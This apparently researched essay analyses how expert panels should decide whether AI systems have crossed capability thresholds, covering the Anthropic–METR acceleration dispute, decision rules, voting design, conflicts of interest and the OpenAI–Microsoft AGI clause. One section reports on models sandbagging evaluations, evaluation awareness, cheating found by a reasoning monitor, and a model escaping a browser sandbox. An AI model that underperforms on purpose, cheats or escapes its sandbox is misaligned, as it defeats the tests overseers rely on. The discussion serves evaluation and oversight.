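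The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support, since staff voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But Cotra's model also helps to assess other claims. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed. In Cotra's model, twice as much labour would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that Anthropic's models had made its staff four times as productive, and even a fourfold gain would raise the overall pace by only half. A panel that treated staff productivity as a measure of overall progress would therefore declare the threshold crossed much too early.

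Cotra judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had not seen the unredacted evidence.

Four days after her post, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its share offering documents filed on 10 November. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the declaration is about the direction of the company's research.

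The August report may have been right, since the pace may have risen after July and the November declaration rests partly on forecasts. But the company went from "not yet" to "met" in under three months, which gave little warning to anyone who had relied on the first statement.

### Low risk and a crossed threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

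These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is deliberately set below the dangerous level. If a panel counted low risk as evidence that a system had not crossed the threshold, the warning could come only after the risk had risen, too late to be useful.

A correct conclusion about risk can also rest on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, which a company would not have when deciding whether to release a model. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public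 reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

### How probable a crossing has to be

Suppose a panel thinks there is a probability p that a system has crossed a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as delayed products and needless restrictions, and let M be the cost of a miss, which includes any harm that earlier precautions would have prevented. If the panel declares a crossing, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Declaring is therefore the better choice when

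pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should declare the threshold crossed once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Declare above |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

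People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the declaration. The researchers who leaned towards "not crossed" in July presumably put the probability below 50% but above 2%, since they still called a crossing plausible. Suppose they all settled on 30%. Someone who thought a false declaration and a missed crossing equally bad would not declare, while someone who thought a missed crossing nine times as bad would. More data might not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how bad each mistake would be.

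It would help if panels and companies stated the probability separately from the verdict. In August, Anthropic published only its verdict, "not yet by a factor of 2". If it had also published "about 30%", readers with different views of the consequences could have drawn their own conclusions.

The panel can apply the rule without knowing F or M, because it needs only their ratio, and often only a rough estimate of it. At a probability of 30%, the panel should declare whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so it need not settle whether the ratio is five or fifty. The rule gives little help when the probability is close to the cutoff for declaring.

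The rule also applies while a study is under way. Suppose that a year of needless precautions does 1 unit of harm, a year without necessary ones does 9, and the probability of a crossing is 30%. Over the eleven weeks that METR's study took, the expected harm would be about 0.15 units with precautions and about 0.57 without them. If a company can lift its precautions afterwards, it should start them before the study, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The case for starting at once is stronger if the harm from a crossing would come early, for example because someone might steal the model.

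M should include only the harm that an earlier declaration would prevent. For an early warning threshold, this harm may be fairly small at first, particularly if the risk is still low. It grows if a missed warning delays work that takes months, such as tightening security before a more capable model arrives.

### Who has to prove what

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Using this ratio in the formula makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The prosecution has to supply the evidence, and the defendant can be acquitted without saying anything.

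When missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which has to show that the probability of a crossing is below 10%. If the evidence is too thin to show this, the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed.

Requiring the company to rule out a crossing also gives it better incentives, because missing evidence then counts against it. If outsiders had to prove a crossing, the company could make that harder by running fewer tests, keeping poor records or refusing access.

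Outsiders often can't supply the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and then returned to its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that conclusion very hard to defend, and recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also learned when each unreleased model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, which an outsider would need to know to plot the models on a graph.

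Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily supplying this evidence to METR. But METR had no power to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and the public could not check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what the evaluators could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

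Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their work. This is a serious concern, because publishing methods for faster AI research could bring on the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. But it justifies keeping the details from rivals and the public, not from whoever makes the finding. A panel with full access could also borrow a rule from civil courts, which may infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case.

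The company should not be the only one to interpret the evidence it supplies. The miscounted survey answer was a small error, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and it was found only because METR, an outside reviewer, was checking. How much a reviewer can check depends on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with that little access can find gaps in an argument but can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient result.

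Even the eleven-week assessment depended on Anthropic's goodwill. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this, which readers need to know to judge how far to trust the assessment. A panel with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about losing access if it criticised a company.

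### Why a failed test proves little

A company that has to show that its model has not crossed a threshold will usually offer tests the model failed. These are weaker evidence than they look, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Success is stronger evidence, since a model that breaks into a well-defended system can break into such systems, provided testers have checked that it had not memorised the method.

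How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how often the test detects the ability when it is present. Call that rate s, and assume that a model without the ability never passes. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability, and the model then fails a test that models without the capability never pass. If the test catches 95% of capable models, the probability falls to about 5%. If the test catches only 60%, it falls to about 29%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should declare the threshold crossed when the probability is above 10%. A failed test would therefore justify not declaring in the first case but not in the second.

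Testers can miss an ability because they prompt the model badly or give it the wrong software, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. They can also stop too soon. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, so a team that had allowed it one day would have recorded a failure.

Running more tests helps less if the tests share a flaw. If a model fails ten tests that use the same poor prompt, those failures are not independent, and a panel that multiplied their probabilities together would be far too confident that the model lacks the capability.

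A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is more likely to succeed if the model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it can tell when people are testing it. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that behaviour similar to that already found might remain undetected.

METR had tried to address the problem when it evaluated GPT-5 the year before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. The review suggested that strategic underperformance was unlikely, but found many instances of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both checks relied on OpenAI, because only it could provide the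 reasoning and answer the questions.

A company that wants a failed test to count as evidence should therefore report how long the model worked, which tools it had, how many set-ups the testers tried and whether they trained the model further on similar tasks. It should also invite outsiders to try to get better results from the model. If a capable team with plenty of time and full access can't get the model to succeed, s is probably high and the failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability. A failure after one attempt with a standard prompt should barely change a panel's view.

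A test that every model passes can't rule out an ability. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the highest level its best task-based tests could measure. This is one reason the August dispute was about the pace of progress rather than what a model could do in a test.

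### Famine and 1.5 degrees

Aid agencies and climate scientists also have to decide when incomplete data are enough to show that a threshold has been crossed, and they handle the uncertainty in opposite ways.

For hunger, the main standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by United Nations agencies, aid organisations and other partners. An area is in famine if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Because surveyors often can't count deaths, especially in a war, the IPC also allows a classification of famine with "reasonable evidence". Analysts can use it when they have clear evidence that an area has passed two of the thresholds and infer from other evidence that it has probably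 passed the third. Both classifications describe equally severe hunger and differ only in the strength of the evidence.

The lesser category matters because deaths are a late sign of famine. The United Nations declared famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011. Later estimates put the death toll at about 260,000, with roughly half of the deaths occurring before the declaration. Even "reasonable evidence" may come too late, so aid agencies also act on earlier phases of the scale and on forecasts.

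The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to try to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but does not specify how to tell when the world has passed that level. In its latest full assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used 20-year averages and dated a crossing to the middle of the 20 years, so scientists using this method can confirm a crossing only about a decade after it happens. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average, but a single year above 1.5 °C does not count as a crossing, because natural variation such as El Niño can make one year unusually hot.

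Averaging over a long period works better for the climate than it would for AI. It prevents a false alarm after one hot year, and governments have good reasons to cut emissions whether or not the world has officially reached 1.5 °C. An AI company that waited ten years for a decision would have replaced its models many times by then.

Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office and his colleagues proposed a faster method in 2023, which combines observations from the past ten years with a forecast for the next ten. Anthropic's "observe or expect" works in much the same way. Both methods allow an earlier decision, but that decision depends partly on a forecast. Climate scientists publish their models and data, so others can repeat the calculation. But Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

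An AI panel could adopt the famine standard's two levels and add a weaker one for a crossing that it can't rule out. OpenAI moved up a similar scale in its statements about Astra, from "cannot rule out" in August to "we now believe" in September. Anthropic's position in July would probably have been at the weakest level. By October METR had direct evidence that the pace had roughly doubled and had inferred that AI was the main cause. This resembles the famine analysts' "reasonable evidence". Such a scale would have let Anthropic report a possible crossing in August without choosing between "met" and "not met".

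### What would have settled the Anthropic case

Waiting for more benchmark scores would have been slow. If models keep arriving at the same rate and the errors in their scores are independent, doubling the length of a trend cuts the uncertainty in its slope to a little over a third of what it was. If the true speed-up is 1.9, a second year of data would narrow METR's interval from 1.5–2.8 to roughly 1.8–2.2 at best. The interval would still include 2, and Anthropic would have spent that year building more models.

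An agreed baseline would have helped more. Before the August report, Anthropic and METR could have agreed which extended period with little AI help had the fastest progress, which models counted, and which assumptions the index would use. The speed-up would still have been somewhat uncertain, but choosing a different analysis could no longer have moved the answer from 1.1 to 2.9.

They also needed a measure closer to research itself, because the AECI can rise only slightly when a model improves greatly at the ability the threshold is about. Mowshowitz gives figures from the August report for an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month's progress, but scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

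Anthropic could have run an experiment to find out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It could have chosen comparable research projects, randomly assigned half to use its newest internal model and the rest to use an older one, and kept staff and computing equal. After a few weeks, METR could have compared how much each group had improved a model for a given amount of computing. The experiment would have slowed half the projects and missed gains that spread from one project to another. But it would have been much better evidence than polls or interviews, in which researchers disagree about whether to credit AI or hiring.

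Finally, Anthropic could have given METR written forecasts in August, such as the score it expected its best internal model to reach by November. METR could have checked these without publishing them. A few accurate forecasts would have made the November declaration more credible, while a few bad ones would have been a reason to trust only what the company had already observed.

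## Who votes, and how the votes are counted

Experts can read the same evidence and still disagree, as METR's team did about Anthropic's models. A panel therefore needs rules on whose judgements count and how to combine them into one answer. People who dislike a result will also question who had a vote, as some astronomers did after the 2006 vote that reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet.

### The vote on Pluto

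In the early 2000s astronomers found several icy bodies beyond Neptune, and one of them, Eris, had more mass than Pluto. Either Eris was a planet too or Pluto wasn't one. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, put the question to its general assembly in Prague.

According to The Space Review, individual members had regained the right to vote on scientific matters earlier at the same assembly, but only if they were in the room for the vote. The Space Review put the membership at almost 10,000. More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the assembly, but many had left by the closing ceremony, when members voted by raising yellow cards. Perek (2006) writes in *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition* that about 400 voters were present, though nobody officially established the number.

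The IAU's definition of a planet passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. The figures people usually quote come from a separate resolution calling Pluto a "dwarf planet", which passed by 237 votes to 157. The IAU (2006) recorded 17 abstentions and Perek gives 30, so the total was either 411 or 424. Either way, fewer than 5% of the members took part in that vote.

Critics have complained about the small number of voters ever since. A better reason to doubt the result is that the voters were not a random sample of the members. They had been able to travel to Prague and had stayed until the last day, and nobody knows how the absent members would have voted. In a random sample of 411, a lead of 80 votes would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the small number alone is not a good reason for doubt. Some astronomers had the opposite complaint, that only people who work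 on planets needed a vote.

The IAU was more careful in 2018, when it considered adding Georges Lemaître's name to Hubble's law on the expansion of the universe. After the assembly in Vienna approved the change, the union held an electronic vote of all its members. The IAU (2018) reports that 4,060 of 11,072 members (37%) voted, 78% of them in favour. About ten times as many members voted as in Prague.

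A wider vote might have made the decision on Pluto harder to dismiss, but it probably would not have ended the argument. In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he was in the "Make Pluto a Planet Again" camp. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, reports that some planetary scientists agree, while many astronomers fear having to count dozens of other worlds as planets too. Many planetary geologists care more about a body's physical properties than its orbit, so a higher turnout would not have made the definition more useful to them.

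Like "planet", "AGI" is a term that many fields use and no single field has the authority to define. It makes sense for a broad electorate of researchers to choose a marker for it. But whether a particular model can break into hardened networks is a question of fact, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of it. The voters on that question should include both people who design and run tests and people who understand the harm. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, but may not notice that the testers used a poor test harness.

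Company staff know the model best and officials know the law, but both can contribute without a vote. The public has a strong claim to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, because it would suffer the consequences of both. Legislators could make that decision on its behalf in advance and leave the panel to judge the evidence.

### What a larger panel adds

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members, a result known as Condorcet's *jury theorem*. Suppose that voters are all equally likely to be right, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority in any odd-numbered group of three or more is then more likely to be right than one voter alone, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if three voters are each right 70% of the time,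 their majority is right 78% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is less accurate.

The theorem supports adding voters only when they are as skilled as those already voting. Adding less skilled voters can make a finding more acceptable, but it can also make it less accurate. Five specialists who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If twelve people who are each right only 55% of the time join them, the majority of the 17 is correct 86% of the time.

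The number of votes needed also matters. If a panel has n members and needs m votes to declare a crossing, the probability of a declaration is

P = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n, and q is the probability that one member votes yes. For members who are right 70% of the time, q is 0.7 if the system has crossed the threshold and 0.3 if it hasn't. With 18 members, the results are as follows.

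| Votes needed out of 18 | False declarations | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 11 | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 27.8% |

The geologists' 60% rule would require 11 votes. Compared with a simple majority of 10, it cuts false declarations from about 2.1% to 0.6% but raises missed crossings from about 6% to 14%. That may be a good tradeoff for AGI, where waiting does little harm.

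Requiring 11 of 18 votes is a bad rule for a danger level. Suppose that the prior probability of a crossing is 50% and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The rule with the lowest expected loss then requires only 8 votes, less than half the panel. Requiring 11 would make the expected loss about six and a half times as high. A body that uses one voting rule for both kinds of threshold will therefore have the wrong rule for at least one of them.

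These figures rest on the assumption that members vote for whatever they think is true. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* points out that members may also care about how their vote looks. In a large committee one vote rarely decides the outcome, so a member can vote to protect their reputation with almost no effect on the decision. If everyone reasons this way, the committee can reach an answer that few of its members believe. A member of an AI panel who expects more ridicule for a false alarm than for a miss has a reason to vote no, and that reason is stronger in a larger panel.

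### When the voters share a mistake

Independence is the theorem's weakest assumption. Members of an AI panel would probably read the same test report from the same company. Many would have trained in the same few university departments and learned to trust the same benchmarks. If the report is misleading, it will mislead most of them at once.

Now suppose that the report in the example is misleading in one case in five, and that each member is then right only 30% of the time. In the other four cases each member is right 80% of the time, so the average is still 70%. With 10 votes needed, false declarations rise from 2.1% to about 19%. Requiring 11 votes lowers the figure only to about 17%. A simple majority of 1,000 members would do no better, because it would be wrong whenever the report was misleading, or 20% of the time.

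A second source of evidence would therefore be a better use of money than more panel members. Two teams could test the model with different software and without seeing each other's results. If their results disagreed, the panel could treat that as a warning that one of the tests is faulty.

### Voting in turn or at once

Voters can also copy one another, which makes their errors less independent. The best evidence comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective. Until July 2007 they voted aloud, one after another. When a chairman asked Dr Katona to start the vote on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

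Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted at the same time, nearly always by pressing a button. They wait until the vote has closed to state how they voted and why. The FDA rejected fully secret ballots because it wanted to link each opinion to the expert who held it.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from voting in turn to voting together to measure how much members had followed each other. Across 10,466 votes on 813 questions, members were unanimous on 48% of the questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted together. Members might also agree because the evidence was clear, so the researchers built a statistical model in which every member has a private view and some also consider earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the members considered earlier votes, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn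 were "herd votes", which went against the member's own private view.

A few such votes can greatly change how a result looks. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of a panel that starts out undecided, herding raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more likely to be swayed than regular ones (55% against 38%). An AI panel would probably bring in temporary specialists for each kind of danger, so it would have good reason to avoid voting in turn.

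Markou and Chan, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, think that copying is only part of the explanation. They studied the transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 votes, and found a similar fall in unanimity, from 45% to 26%. But the discussions before the votes had changed too: they covered a wider range of subjects, quieter members spoke more, and the share of questions addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Members who can't see how their colleagues vote before casting their own votes have to use the discussion to find out what their colleagues know. Markou and Chan estimate that the broader discussions accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity.

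The recommendations may have improved as well. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved without a boxed warning (its most serious safety label), 14 of 43 later received one under the old system, compared with 6 of 68 under the new. The committees recommended 72% of the drugs they evaluated under the new system, up from 67%, so greater strictness does not explain the change. Withdrawals from the market also fell, from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, but these numbers are too small to show much.

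All the committees changed on the same day, so the researchers had no control group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. There had been less time for newer drugs' side effects to emerge, though the fall in boxed warnings remained after Markou and Chan adjusted for this. The effect on unanimity is well established, while the effect on safety is plausible but could be partly due to other reforms.

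False unanimity is harmful because officials trust unanimous votes. Markou and Chan cite figures showing that the FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but only 81.8% of those backed by a majority. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in online communities that hold elections in which members vote publicly, one after another. Later voters tended to defer to the earlier discussion, so a wide margin overstated how many people had looked into the candidate, although the choices seemed sound.

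Voting one after another can help in some settings. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, found that students learned more when they could see earlier votes on a collection of explanations, probably because the votes helped them find the good ones. Seeing earlier votes helps people search through a lot of material, but a panel ruling on one model has nothing to search for and needs each member's own judgement.

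Simultaneous voting does not remove every influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA's heart device panel, found that members seated where they would speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. The study covered only split votes, so it provides little evidence of how often members agreed because they copied each other. A chair could easily reduce the effect by changing the speaking order and collecting a short written view from each member before the discussion.

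### Asking experts for numbers

*Structured expert elicitation* changes the discussion as well as the ballot. In a typical version, each expert privately gives a best estimate, a range and reasons. An organiser shows everyone the answers without names, the group discusses why they differ, and each expert then privately revises their own. The organiser combines the final answers by a rule agreed beforehand, so the group can reach a result even if the experts still disagree.

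Some versions also test the experts. In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer extra questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges are narrow and reliable get more weight. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this method with a plain average across 33 professional studies. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked the combined answers against the rest. Weighting by performance did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined accuracy with precision, because it produced much narrower ranges. The plain average captured the true answer somewhat more reliably. It may therefore be the safer choice for a danger level, where overconfidence is the greater risk.

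Testing experts is still useful for choosing them. Mark Burgman and his colleagues reported in 2011 that experts agreed about which of their peers would do best on a set of questions, but that these rankings poorly predicted how well those peers did. A body that appoints the most famous AI researchers could therefore end up with a mediocre panel. It could instead ask candidates to forecast the test scores of models due out in the next few months, and appoint those whose forecasts were accurate.

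Such trials mostly concern quantities that someone can later check. If a company holds back a model, nobody may ever learn whether it could have caused a disaster, so a panel can test its members only on the measurable parts of the problem. OpenAI surveyed 14 biology experts about where to set its provisional thresholds, but there is no published record of how accurate those experts are.

### Pay, shares and access

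A member who works for an AI company or holds its shares could gain or lose a great deal from a finding, and it is not always obvious which. For example, investors might welcome an official declaration of AGI but dread a finding that delays a release. A ban on owning any shares would exclude almost everyone with a pension, so a sensible conflict-of-interest rule would cover shares that a member has chosen to hold, as well as salaries, consulting fees and research grants from AI companies.

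Depending on a company for access to its models can also create a conflict of interest, as METR acknowledged about its own work. The company's rivals have a conflict too, because a finding that delays its model helps them.

Another problem arises when people who make a proposal also vote on it, as they do in geology. A scientist who has spent two years designing a test will be slow to admit that it measures the wrong thing. That scientist should explain the test to the panel and answer questions about it, but not vote.

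The usual objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they exclude the people who know most. A study reported in The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures* concluded that FDA committees free of all conflicts would be expensive to assemble and would probably lack many of the best-qualified experts. The evidence that conflicts bias votes is also weaker than one might expect. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but that members with financial ties under a broader measure were less likely to. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their ties did.

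These results may not carry over to AI. Many drug companies compete for the advice of a large medical profession, whereas a few AI companies employ much of the relevant talent and pay partly in shares that could make a member rich. The FDA also screened its members and excluded some conflicts, so the studies can't show what would happen without such rules.

Experts can also contribute without voting. Markou and Chan found that discussions were broader when some members had declared conflicts, presumably because those members knew things the others didn't. A panel can keep most of that benefit by letting company staff and other experts with conflicts present evidence, take questions and correct factual errors, then asking them to leave before the vote. It would lose some of the benefit, because a witness has less reason than a voter to listen to the other side, but its decision would be much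 easier to defend.

The rules for financial interests should not apply to strong opinions. Nearly everyone qualified to judge whether AGI has arrived has already commented on it publicly, so excluding them all would leave almost no one qualified to serve on the panel. It is enough to appoint people with different views and publish each member's earlier statements on the subject.

### A vote or a written opinion

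A yes-or-no vote does not record how sure each member is. Suppose all 18 members of a panel think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a danger level. If the chair asks whether it has, all 18 will vote no, and the public will hear that the experts were unanimous. If the panel is supposed to declare a crossing when the chance is at least 10%, the vote gave the wrong answer.

In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) examined how often voters find it hard to choose between two options. They read 990 explanations that members of the FDA's cancer drug committee gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 9.3% mentioned any difficulty in choosing, though one member said, "It was 51-49 in my head". The researchers concluded that a plain vote usually captures members' views and that votes on a numerical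 scale could be harder to interpret. Members had more trouble deciding whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than whether the FDA should approve it, even though the two questions seem closely related.

An AI panel has a stronger reason to use numbers than a drug committee, which usually has the results of clinical trials, because the AI panel would often have to act on a probability well below one half. It could publish a written opinion that gives each member's probability, the main reasons for it, and the arguments of those who disagreed, as WHO did after its committee split over mpox. Readers could then see whether the doubters had found a flaw in the tests or wanted more of them, and could later check whose estimates had been closest.

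A law still needs a yes or no, so the panel needs a rule for turning 18 probabilities into one. With a plain average, a single member can decide the result. If 17 members say 8% and one says 100%, the average is about 13%, which is above a 10% cutoff. The median, or middle answer, avoids this but can fail to reflect a large and worried minority. If ten members say 5% and eight say 60%, the median is 5%, although nearly half the panel thinks a crossing is more likely than not. Dropping the single highest and single lowest answers before averaging gives a sensible result in both cases, 8% in the first and about 29% in the second.

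## What follows from a declaration, and how the stakes affect the finding

A panel can weigh the evidence carefully and still decide badly if too much depends on the answer. When a declaration automatically stops a release or ends a contract, people take it seriously, but everyone with something to lose also has a reason to influence the finding. Nobody loses anything from a careless declaration if it has no consequences.

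The formula for how probable a crossing has to be can include this pressure. Let F again be the cost to society of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Suppose that the person deciding also loses an amount B by declaring, whether or not the declaration is correct. If they count their own loss equally with society's, they will declare only when the probability p satisfies

p > (F + B) / (F + M)

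If the harm from a missed declaration (M) is nine times the harm from a false one (F), a decider with no private stake should declare once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 10%. If declaring would also bring the decider a private loss (B) five times as large as F, this cutoff rises to 60%, and if B is as large as M, they will never declare. Someone who profits from declaring has a negative B and will declare too readily. For example, when M and F are equal, the cutoff should be 50%, but a private gain worth 80% of F lowers it to 10%. Even an honest decider can be swayed this way, because people are often less critical of evidence that favours the answer they want.

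### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing but did not want an investor to control the technology it was founded to develop for everyone. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to what came afterwards.

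The 36-page contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. The contract became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's 2019 announcement had described AGI differently, as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A system might outperform people at most jobs without meeting the 2019 description.

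Microsoft probably expected to lose little by accepting the clause. In an early 2018 email from the lawsuit, which GeekWire examined in January 2026, the head of Microsoft's AI research recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to earn far more from cloud computing than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft also obtained a right to approve major changes to OpenAI's structure, which later gave it the power to renegotiate the clause.

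In 2023, according to the technology news site The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft added a much more concrete test. They would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Willison (2026) reprints the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

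Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence but is a poor marker of it. A company could earn $100 billion from a useful but narrow product, while a system that matched people at everything might earn much less if rivals sold similar ones cheaply. The test also required a forecast, because a system may be able to generate profits it has not yet generated. The test suited the investors, since OpenAI could not cut them off by declaring AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay them in full.

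By 2025 the clause appeared to put a lot of money at stake. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which required Microsoft's approval. In June The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the clause removed. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reported that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish the conversion by the end of the year. GeekWire reported from the trial that a Microsoft executive later testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval, though a company can also gain a lot by delaying its answer.

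OpenAI and Microsoft reached a compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those that came after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, unless that access had already ended in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI.

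The new terms made a declaration less damaging to Microsoft, but the panel would still have faced strong pressure. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which GeekWire puts at more than $20 billion in 2025. If the percentage applied to all of that revenue, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI at least $4 billion a year.

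The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's main fear. But its work began with OpenAI's declaration, so it could not have acted if OpenAI never made one. That would be a serious flaw in a panel meant to decide whether an AI had crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

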